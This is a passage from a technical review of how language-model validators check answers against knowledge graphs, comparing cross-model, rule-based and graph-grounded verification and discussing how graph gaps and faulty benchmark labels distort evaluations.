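| Validator | Verdicts that were right | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Accepted answers that were correct |
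|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain request | 22% | 11% | 9% | 13% |
| o3, plain request | 58% | 55% | 22% | 21% |
| o3, three stages | 82% | 89% | 66% | 31% |
| Five models, majority vote | 45% | 38% | 9% | 18% |
| Five models, all must accept | 79% | 86% | 68% | 25% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 85% | 94% | 75% | 40% |

The compound strategies gave more right verdicts, but they also rejected most of the correct answers. The share of right verdicts is a poor measure here, because a validator that rejected every answer would have scored 87%, higher than any in the table. The last column is more informative, and it shows a real improvement from o3's plain request to the three-stage version, although the three-stage version lost many correct answers.

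The closest thing to a test of a second model is the comparison between o3's three stages and the version in which Gemini must also accept. The share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 31% (22 of 71) to 40% (16 of 40), but these numbers are too small to show that Gemini helped. More models can also make the verdicts worse. Nie and colleagues found that weaker validators diluted the judgement of stronger ones in the five-model vote.

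With simple prompts, the models overrated their own answers, and OpenAI's models also overrated answers from other OpenAI models. The three-stage version of o3 removed most of this bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more exam questions correctly than o3, but o3 judged answers better when both models were given simple prompts.

On the unsolved questions, people checked 91 of the answers that the three-stage validator had accepted and found only ten correct. Many of the wrong ones cited publications that don't exist, and a search of a library catalogue would have exposed many of these.

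### What outside knowledge adds

*VerifiAgent* (2025) describes a validator that combines a model's own review with tools such as a search engine. Removing the review noticeably lowered accuracy, but removing the tools lowered it more, almost to the baseline.

*Schema-Aware Planning and Hybrid Knowledge Toolset for Reliable Knowledge Graph Triple Verification* (2026) reports a similar test with a knowledge graph. The task was to judge whether single triples are true, which is simpler than checking a whole answer. Removing the system's graph tools lowered its accuracy by 8.7 points on one dataset and 9.9 on another, while removing its sources outside the graph lowered it by 11.4 and 13.1 points.

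*MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) adds a knowledge graph to a validator that already checks claims against text. Small language models compare each claim in a medical answer with retrieved passages and give it a support score. A separate program scores the same claim against a medical knowledge graph. The system combines the two scores only if the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score is below 0.3, which happened for about 12% of the claims it could link to the graph.

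In one example, the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections received a text score of 0.93, because the passages did not mention Reye's syndrome, a dangerous reaction. The graph score of 0.05 brought the combined score down to 0.18, so the system correctly marked the claim as unsupported.

Ji and colleagues report that on claims whose verdict changed when they added the graph, agreement with human labels rose from 63.4% to 69.8%. These figures are hard to interpret. If a verdict flips between "supported" and "not supported", a human label can match only one of the two, so the percentages should total at most 100. They total 133.2, so they probably describe different sets of claims.

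The benefit also depends on how much the graph covers. One of the two graphs Ji and colleagues tested covered only 62.7% of the entity pairs in the claims. For one model, adding this graph without the safeguard raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 14.6% to 27.3%. They attribute the rise to false contradictions on claims the graph didn't cover.

### Rules compared with a model reviewer

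Some checks need no judgement. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) compares fixed rules with a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, as checkers of argument graphs. Unlike knowledge graphs, which store facts, argument graphs have statements from a text as nodes, and their edges show which statements support or attack others.

The researchers started with 112 hand-annotated graphs. They damaged copies by removing a required field, duplicating an identifier, adding a link to a missing item, or making statements support each other in a circle. This produced 404 graphs with one defect each. The model reviewed every graph three times.

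| | Fixed rules | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Defects flagged at least once in three reviews | 100% | 96–100%, depending on the type |
| Correct graphs it objected to | 0% | 9.8% |
| Correct graphs on which its verdict changed between identical requests | 0% | 6.2% |
| Median time | about 1 ms | 2,758 ms |

The rules scored perfectly because they define what counts as a defect, so the model's results are more informative. The model found nearly all the defects, but it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs. If one graph in 20 were defective, about two thirds of the graphs it flagged would be correct. The graphs had only three to ten nodes each, and the model might miss more defects in larger ones.

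Rules detect only violations of what the schema declares. In a further test, the model generated its own version of each graph, including a label for the type of reasoning in every argument. The model always used allowed values in the fields where the schema listed them. But the schema accepted any text for the reasoning type, and 24 of the 112 graphs contained at least one label that did not belong. The rules therefore could not flag these labels, and the reviewer had no criterion for rejecting them.

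A language model can check some things that no one has written a rule for, such as whether a query fits the question. This is how the judge in the UniProt study by Orzechowski and colleagues caught errors that no type rule covers. Bąba and Chudziak propose running the rules on everything and using the model only for questions that rules can't settle.

### Fixed checks first, then another provider's model

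CLEAR-Med, described in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026), follows that order. It was designed to answer questions about 532 newborns with brain injury caused by a lack of oxygen around birth. It queries a clinical table with about 1,300 variables rather than a knowledge graph, but a similar design could work with SPARQL.

1. ChatGPT writes an SQL query, runs it and drafts an answer.
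2. Fixed checks test whether the query only reads data, whether it uses the right patients and columns, and whether the arithmetic, units and ranges are valid.
3. If these checks pass, Claude, a model from another provider, reviews the question, query, result and draft. It also receives a list of clinical constraints that people wrote in advance.
4. Claude accepts the draft, asks for a repair or abstains. A failed fixed check also triggers a repair.

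The validator can only send an instruction back to ChatGPT and can't write a replacement number itself. ChatGPT must then run a new query and go through every check again. The system allows one repair and abstains after a second failure or if the validator is unavailable.

The drafts from step 1 answered 25 questions, each asked five times, and 83 of the 125 answers were correct (66.4%, with a confidence interval from 48.0% to 83.2%). ChatGPT without database tools got 15 right (12.0%). Dehkalani and colleagues have not yet tested the fixed checks, Claude's review or the abstentions on these questions, so the gain of 54.4 points comes from access to the database and instructions for using it. The 66.4% may be too high, because the researchers used errors on the same 25 questions to correct the prompt and the reference answers.

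They do prove a guarantee about the complete system, which returns an answer only if every fixed check passes. If the database runs queries correctly and no check passes an answer that lacks the property it tests for, every returned answer has all the properties the checks test for.

This proof would still hold if Claude accepted every draft it saw, so it doesn't show that the second model is useful. It also covers only what someone has turned into a check. A query could use valid columns and correct arithmetic but compare the wrong clinical outcome, and that error would reach the user unless Claude noticed it.

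### The missing on-off test

No paired evaluation of a separate language model that consults a knowledge graph seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, though one could easily go unnoticed in such a scattered field. Several studies come close:

- Gashkov and colleagues published before-and-after counts for their query filter, but the filtering models saw no facts from Wikidata.
- Su and colleagues tested KGARevion without its review step, but the reviewer is a copy of the reasoner and may make similar mistakes.
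- KG-Guard, the validator that Sawczyn and colleagues trained, reads the graph but is not a language model.
- *HabitatAgent* (2026) describes a housing adviser whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% without its validation stage. The totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction, or how much of the effect came from another model's judgement.

A clean test would give the same saved drafts to four reviewers: the reasoner's own model and a different model, each with and without facts from the graph. Comparing the results would show what a different model adds, what the graph adds, and whether a different model is still useful once the reasoner's own model has the facts.

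### Calls and delay

Cross-model verification takes at least three model calls, compared with one for a single answer. The two reasoners can run at the same time, so the delay grows less than the number of calls, but a reviewer that reads the draft can't start until the draft is finished. The three-stage UQ validator makes up to nine judgements per answer, or 18 when two models must both accept it.

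Repairs add more delay. In one trial of CLEAR-Med's query-writing stage, ChatGPT took nearly three minutes to answer a question. A repair runs that stage again, so it could roughly double the wait.

If a developer can run several reviews, varying them probably makes sense. *Multi-Agent Verification* (2025) reports that a diverse set of verifiers generally did better than the same number of calls to the best single verifier.

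Small specialised validators are much cheaper. Ji and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts on medical claims. Together they took about 0.3 seconds and cost about $0.0004 per claim, compared with 2.1 seconds and $0.02 for GPT-4.1. They gave the same verdict as GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of claims, but most claims were neither supported nor contradicted by the text. On claims that GPT-4.1 marked as contradicted, which matter most for validation, their F1 score was only 0.41.

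## When the graph or the test answers are wrong

A validator can apply its rules correctly and still reach the wrong verdict because the graph has gaps and errors. The answer key researchers use to score the validator can also be wrong, so a validator that helps may appear to do harm, or the reverse.

### Four faults and the verdicts they cause

| Fault | What the graph holds | Verdict on the correct answer | Verdict on a wrong answer |
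|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | No publisher for the novel *Writers & Lovers* | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outdated fact | Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as president of Peru | Flag | Pass, if the answer is Humala |
| False fact | Cork as Bram Stoker's birthplace | Flag | Pass, if the answer is Cork |
| Fact under another name | "Federal Republic of Germany", where the answer is "Germany" | Flag, if the system fails to match the names | Flag |

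The missing publisher is a real case from *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which reports that Wikidata had an entry for the novel but did not list its publisher. Wikidata also recorded that John Prine had won a Grammy, but not that he won it for the album *Fair & Square*.

Outdated and false facts do more damage than missing ones when the system rewrites flagged answers, because a system that treats the graph as correct will replace its answer with the wrong fact. When a fact is missing, the reasoner has no replacement to copy, so it may well keep its answer.

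A graph can also contain contradictions. In *ARK-V1* (2025), the graph listed the Persian work *Kelidar* as both a short story and a novel. Three models found the short story label first, kept searching, and then based their answers on the novel label. A validator that stopped at the first triple could have reached the opposite verdict.

### Why "not in the graph" should mean "unknown"

The alternative to the closed-world assumption is the open-world rule, which *When Verification Fails* (2026) defines as rejecting a claim only if the evidence contradicts it. A validator can follow this rule by accepting claims the graph supports, flagging those it contradicts and marking the rest as unknown.

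*Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* proves that no fixed keep-or-reject rule can replace the third verdict. The same graph can be consistent with two worlds, one in which an unrecorded claim is true and one in which it is false. A fixed rule has the same evidence in both worlds, so it makes the same decision in both and is wrong in one. The paper recommends labelling such a claim "unsupported" and then checking further, searching again or abstaining.

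Suppose a reasoner answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. The graph holds the necessary fact for 80% of the questions it got right and 80% of those it got wrong, and the validator never errs when the fact is there.

| How the validator reads a gap | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 40 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 100% |
| False | 50 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 21% |

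Treating facts missing from the graph as false raises the catch rate from 80% to 100%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 0% to 20%. The ten extra wrong answers it catches are the hardest to repair because the graph lacks the correct facts for them. If the system withholds flagged answers instead of repairing them, it loses 190 correct answers to stop those ten wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses more than 19 times the points a correct answer earns.

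Gaps in real graphs are probably not spread evenly. Graphs tend to contain little about obscure people and places, and language models also make more mistakes about them, so a missing fact may be a weak sign that the answer is wrong. That justifies checking the answer further but not rejecting it.

The problem grows with the number of facts in a claim. The checker in *A Graph-based Verification Framework for Fact-Checking* (2025) can label each triple only true or false, and it rejects the whole claim at the first false one. If it labeled triples missing from the invented graph as false, it would reject 49% of true three-triple claims (1 − 0.8³). Professional fact-checkers allow for missing evidence. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, mention a five-point scale whose last verdict is "uncheckable".

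An open-world validator needs a way to recognise contradictions, since graphs seldom record that something is false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of whether Bob Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. Even a graph with 500 Dylan songs can only support the answer "maybe", unless it lists a different composer for the anthem. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) describes a compromise, the local closed-world assumption, which treats the graph as complete for an entity's relation once it lists at least one value. This is sensible for birthplaces, because a person has only one, but it fails for brothers, because a graph that lists one may omit another.

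### Which missing facts matter

The share of facts missing from a graph is a poor predictor of how much worse the answers get. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 question-answering systems on 1,050 questions, first with all the supporting facts and then with about 30% of them removed. F1 fell by 10.3 to 21.3 points when the missing facts were those closest to the answer, and by 1.9 to 12.1 points when facts were removed at random. Removing facts around the entity named in the question made little difference to most systems, and one older system gained 24.1 points, presumably because there were fewer facts to distract it.

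These systems read the facts before answering, and none had a separate validator. But a validator that checks an answer against the graph also needs the facts next to that answer in the graph. A graph that is 90% complete could therefore be nearly useless to it on a topic where those facts are missing.

When a fact is missing from a graph, the remaining facts sometimes imply it. In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a graph that no longer states that Jaxon Bieber is Justin Bieber's brother, but still lists both as children of Jeremy Bieber. Most of the systems they tested struggled to infer missing answers from the remaining facts.

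Filling gaps by inference also has risks. Zhou and colleagues found their rules automatically and kept a rule if its conclusion was in the graph at least 30% of the time its conditions held. One such rule derives a phone's series from its successor's. The conclusion is plausible, but a validator should not treat it as a recorded fact.

Most tests of incomplete graphs delete facts at random, but Liu, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate over Mixed-knowledge* that real gaps are irregular and unpredictable. They built a question set from real updates, so the answers include knowledge the older graph lacks.

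### What happens when the graph is full of errors

In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged a graph to find out when it stops helping. Their benchmark, OKGQA, asks open-ended questions such as why Nixon resigned. The system retrieves facts from DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia, and the model uses them to write a paragraph. The main score, FActScore, is the share of the paragraph's individual statements that Wikipedia supports.

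GPT-4o scored 55.3% when given no facts and 54.3% when asked to reason step by step without the graph. With the graph intact, it scored 72.5% when given separate triples and 75.6% when given paths through the graph.

A second version of the benchmark, OKGQA-P, disturbs the graph in four ways:

- Relation swapping: two triples exchange their relations.
- Relation replacement: a triple gets a different, incorrect relation.
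- Edge rewiring: a triple points to an entity that has no direct link to its subject.
- Edge deletion: a triple disappears.

Triples and paths from the damaged graph still beat step-by-step reasoning until about 50% of the graph's triples were disturbed, or about 40% when the disturbance was relation replacement. Connected subgraphs, which keep more of the surrounding facts, were less affected by the damage than either. Graph facts therefore still reduced hallucinations when a large minority were wrong or missing.

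This tolerance probably doesn't carry over to a separate validator, which Sui and colleagues did not test. A model that reads a list of facts can ignore one that looks absurd, but a strict validator that compares one claim with one triple has no other evidence. If 40% of the triples are false, it will flag about 40% of correct claims. False edges also made FAITH's scores less accurate. In Jwa and colleagues' system, most of the false facts that led to a wrong answer got past both of its checks.

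In OKGQA, DBpedia and FActScore both rely on Wikipedia, which could bias the scoring in the graph's favour. The shared source seems to have had little effect, because the improvement was similar on SAFE, a second score that uses Google searches. With triples, the share of unsupported statements in GPT-4o's answers fell by about 38% on both measures (from 44.7% to 27.5% on FActScore, and from 17.5% to 10.8% on SAFE). However, Google searches often lead to Wikipedia too.

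Random damage is also easier to notice than many real errors. *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) points out that language models now build many graphs by extracting triples from documents, and that they can add plausible facts the documents don't support. If the same model then acts as the reasoner, it may treat its own mistakes in the graph as confirmation.

### Errors in the answer key

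In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manually checked more than 1,000 question and answer pairs from 16 public datasets while developing KGQAGen, a system for generating better questions. Two annotators reviewed each pair and settled disagreements by discussion.

On average, they judged 57% of the pairs to be correct. The figure was 52% for WebQSP, from a sample of 100, and 49.3% for ComplexWebQuestions, from a sample of 300. Most of the other samples had only 60 pairs. The audit also has small inconsistencies, such as giving the correct share for MetaQA as 20% in one place and 25% in another.

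The reference answers, or labels, had three kinds of error:

- Incorrect. "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" has the answer "2005".
- Outdated. "Who is the president of Peru now?" has the answer Ollanta Humala.
- Incomplete. A question about the animals that support the British coat of arms lists the lion but not the unicorn.

Some questions were also flawed. "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to a character in *The Great Gatsby*, a neighbour in a comic strip or several athletes. "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?" has no factual answer. Zhang and colleagues counted poor questions as well as wrong labels, so the audit doesn't show that 48% of WebQSP's labels are false. An outdated label may also have been right originally.

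Exact-match scoring adds further errors. WebQSP's answer to "What is the Australian dollar called?" is "AUD", so a system that answers "Australian dollar" gets no credit. On KGQAGen-10k, a set of 10,787 questions that Zhang and colleagues generated from Wikidata, GPT-4o scored 45.3% by exact match and 54.2% when a second model could also accept answers with the same meaning.

Differences in wording can also exaggerate the benefit of a graph. When GPT-4o received the exact facts behind each question, its score rose by 37.2 points when graded by exact match but only 30.7 when graded on meaning. Some of the exact-match gain probably came from copying the graph's spelling of names. A validator that changes "Australian dollar" to "AUD" would likewise get credit for a fix, even though the answer is no more correct.

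The effect is not universal. In *MissDiag*, switching from exact wording to meaning changed the measured losses by no more than a point.

Scoring can also be too loose. Zhou and colleagues found studies that count an answer as correct if the right name appears anywhere in it. A rewrite can then look like an improvement because it adds several more names.

### How wrong labels distort paired counts

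A paired evaluation uses the labels to decide whether a change fixed or corrupted an answer. WebQSP's label for "When did Michael Jordan return to the NBA?" is 1984, the year he first joined, but he returned in 1995.

| First answer | Final answer | Label | What really happened | What the test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 1995 | 1984 | Fixed | Corrupted |
| 1993 | 1995 | 1984 | Fixed | No change |
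| Peru's current president | Humala | Humala | Corrupted | Fixed |

If label errors are random and rarely match the pipeline's answers, they mostly hide some of the validator's fixes and corruptions. In the earlier hypothetical example, the reasoner is 80% accurate, and the validator fixes 40 of 1,000 answers and corrupts 16. With a fifth of the labels wrong, the test would show about 32 fixes and 13 corruptions, and the measured net gain would shrink from 24 answers to 19. The developer would then need about 950 questions to detect the gain reliably, instead of 755.

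Label errors that match the graph's errors are worse, because they count a correct answer changed to a wrong one as a fix. Suppose a reasoner answers 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, the graph is wrong about 100 of them, and the labels come from the same graph. If the validator always replaces the reasoner's answer with the graph's, measured accuracy rises from whatever the reasoner scored to 100%, while true accuracy stays at 90%.

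On the 900 questions where the graph is right, the reasoner makes 90 mistakes and the validator fixes them all. On the other 100, the reasoner gives 90 correct answers and the validator replaces them all with wrong ones, so true accuracy is 90% both before and after validation.

The test, however, marks the reasoner wrong on all 100 questions with false labels, assuming none of its ten real mistakes there matches the graph. Measured accuracy therefore rises from 81% to 100%, with 190 fixes and no corruptions. This measured improvement would be highly significant under McNemar's test, and a larger test set would only make the false conclusion look more certain.

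A validator that always uses the graph's answer is exactly as accurate as the graph. It helps only if the graph is right more often than the reasoner on the questions users ask. If the reasoner is 95% accurate, fewer than one in 20 of the relevant facts in the graph can be wrong for the validator to help.

### When the validator and the test share a source

Taking the test answers from the same graph the validator uses also hides that graph's gaps. Zhou and colleagues point out that WebQSP, ComplexWebQuestions and GrailQA, another Freebase collection, include only questions whose reference query returned an answer from the graph. A validator that treats every missing fact as false can therefore do well on these tests, as long as it uses the full original graph, but reject many correct answers in real use.

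Cleaner labels don't remove this advantage. Zhang and colleagues found 289 of 300 sampled pairs in KGQAGen-10k to be correct, a much higher share than in the older sets. But their system accepted a question only if a Wikidata query returned the intended answer, so the set still leaves out facts that Wikidata lacks.

Jwa and colleagues derived answers from MetaQA's film graph that matched the dataset's labels 99.9% of the time. In the audit, however, Zhang and colleagues accepted no more than a quarter of the MetaQA pairs they sampled. Many of the derived answers therefore agree with the graph but would fail a check against real-world facts.

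Gaps become visible again when the test answers and the evidence come from separate sources. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) examines InfoSeek, a set of questions about images, with labels from Wikidata and evidence from Wikipedia. In a first pass, a language model found no support in the matching articles for about 22% of the labels. Some of those labels may be true. If so, a validator that treated missing support as an error would reject correct answers, and this test would count those rejections as mistakes.

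A shared source is appropriate for questions about what that source contains. If a user asks how many claims an insurer's database contains, the database is the right authority by definition. The generated UniProt questions were similar. A shared source is a problem when a test uses a graph to decide what is true in the world.

A developer can correct most of these distortions without checking the whole answer key. Answers that the validator leaves unchanged can't affect its net gain, so a person only needs to check the changed ones against an independent source. That should include changed answers whose score stayed the same, because a real fix on a mislabelled question may be scored as one wrong answer replacing another. The reviewer should not know which answer came first.
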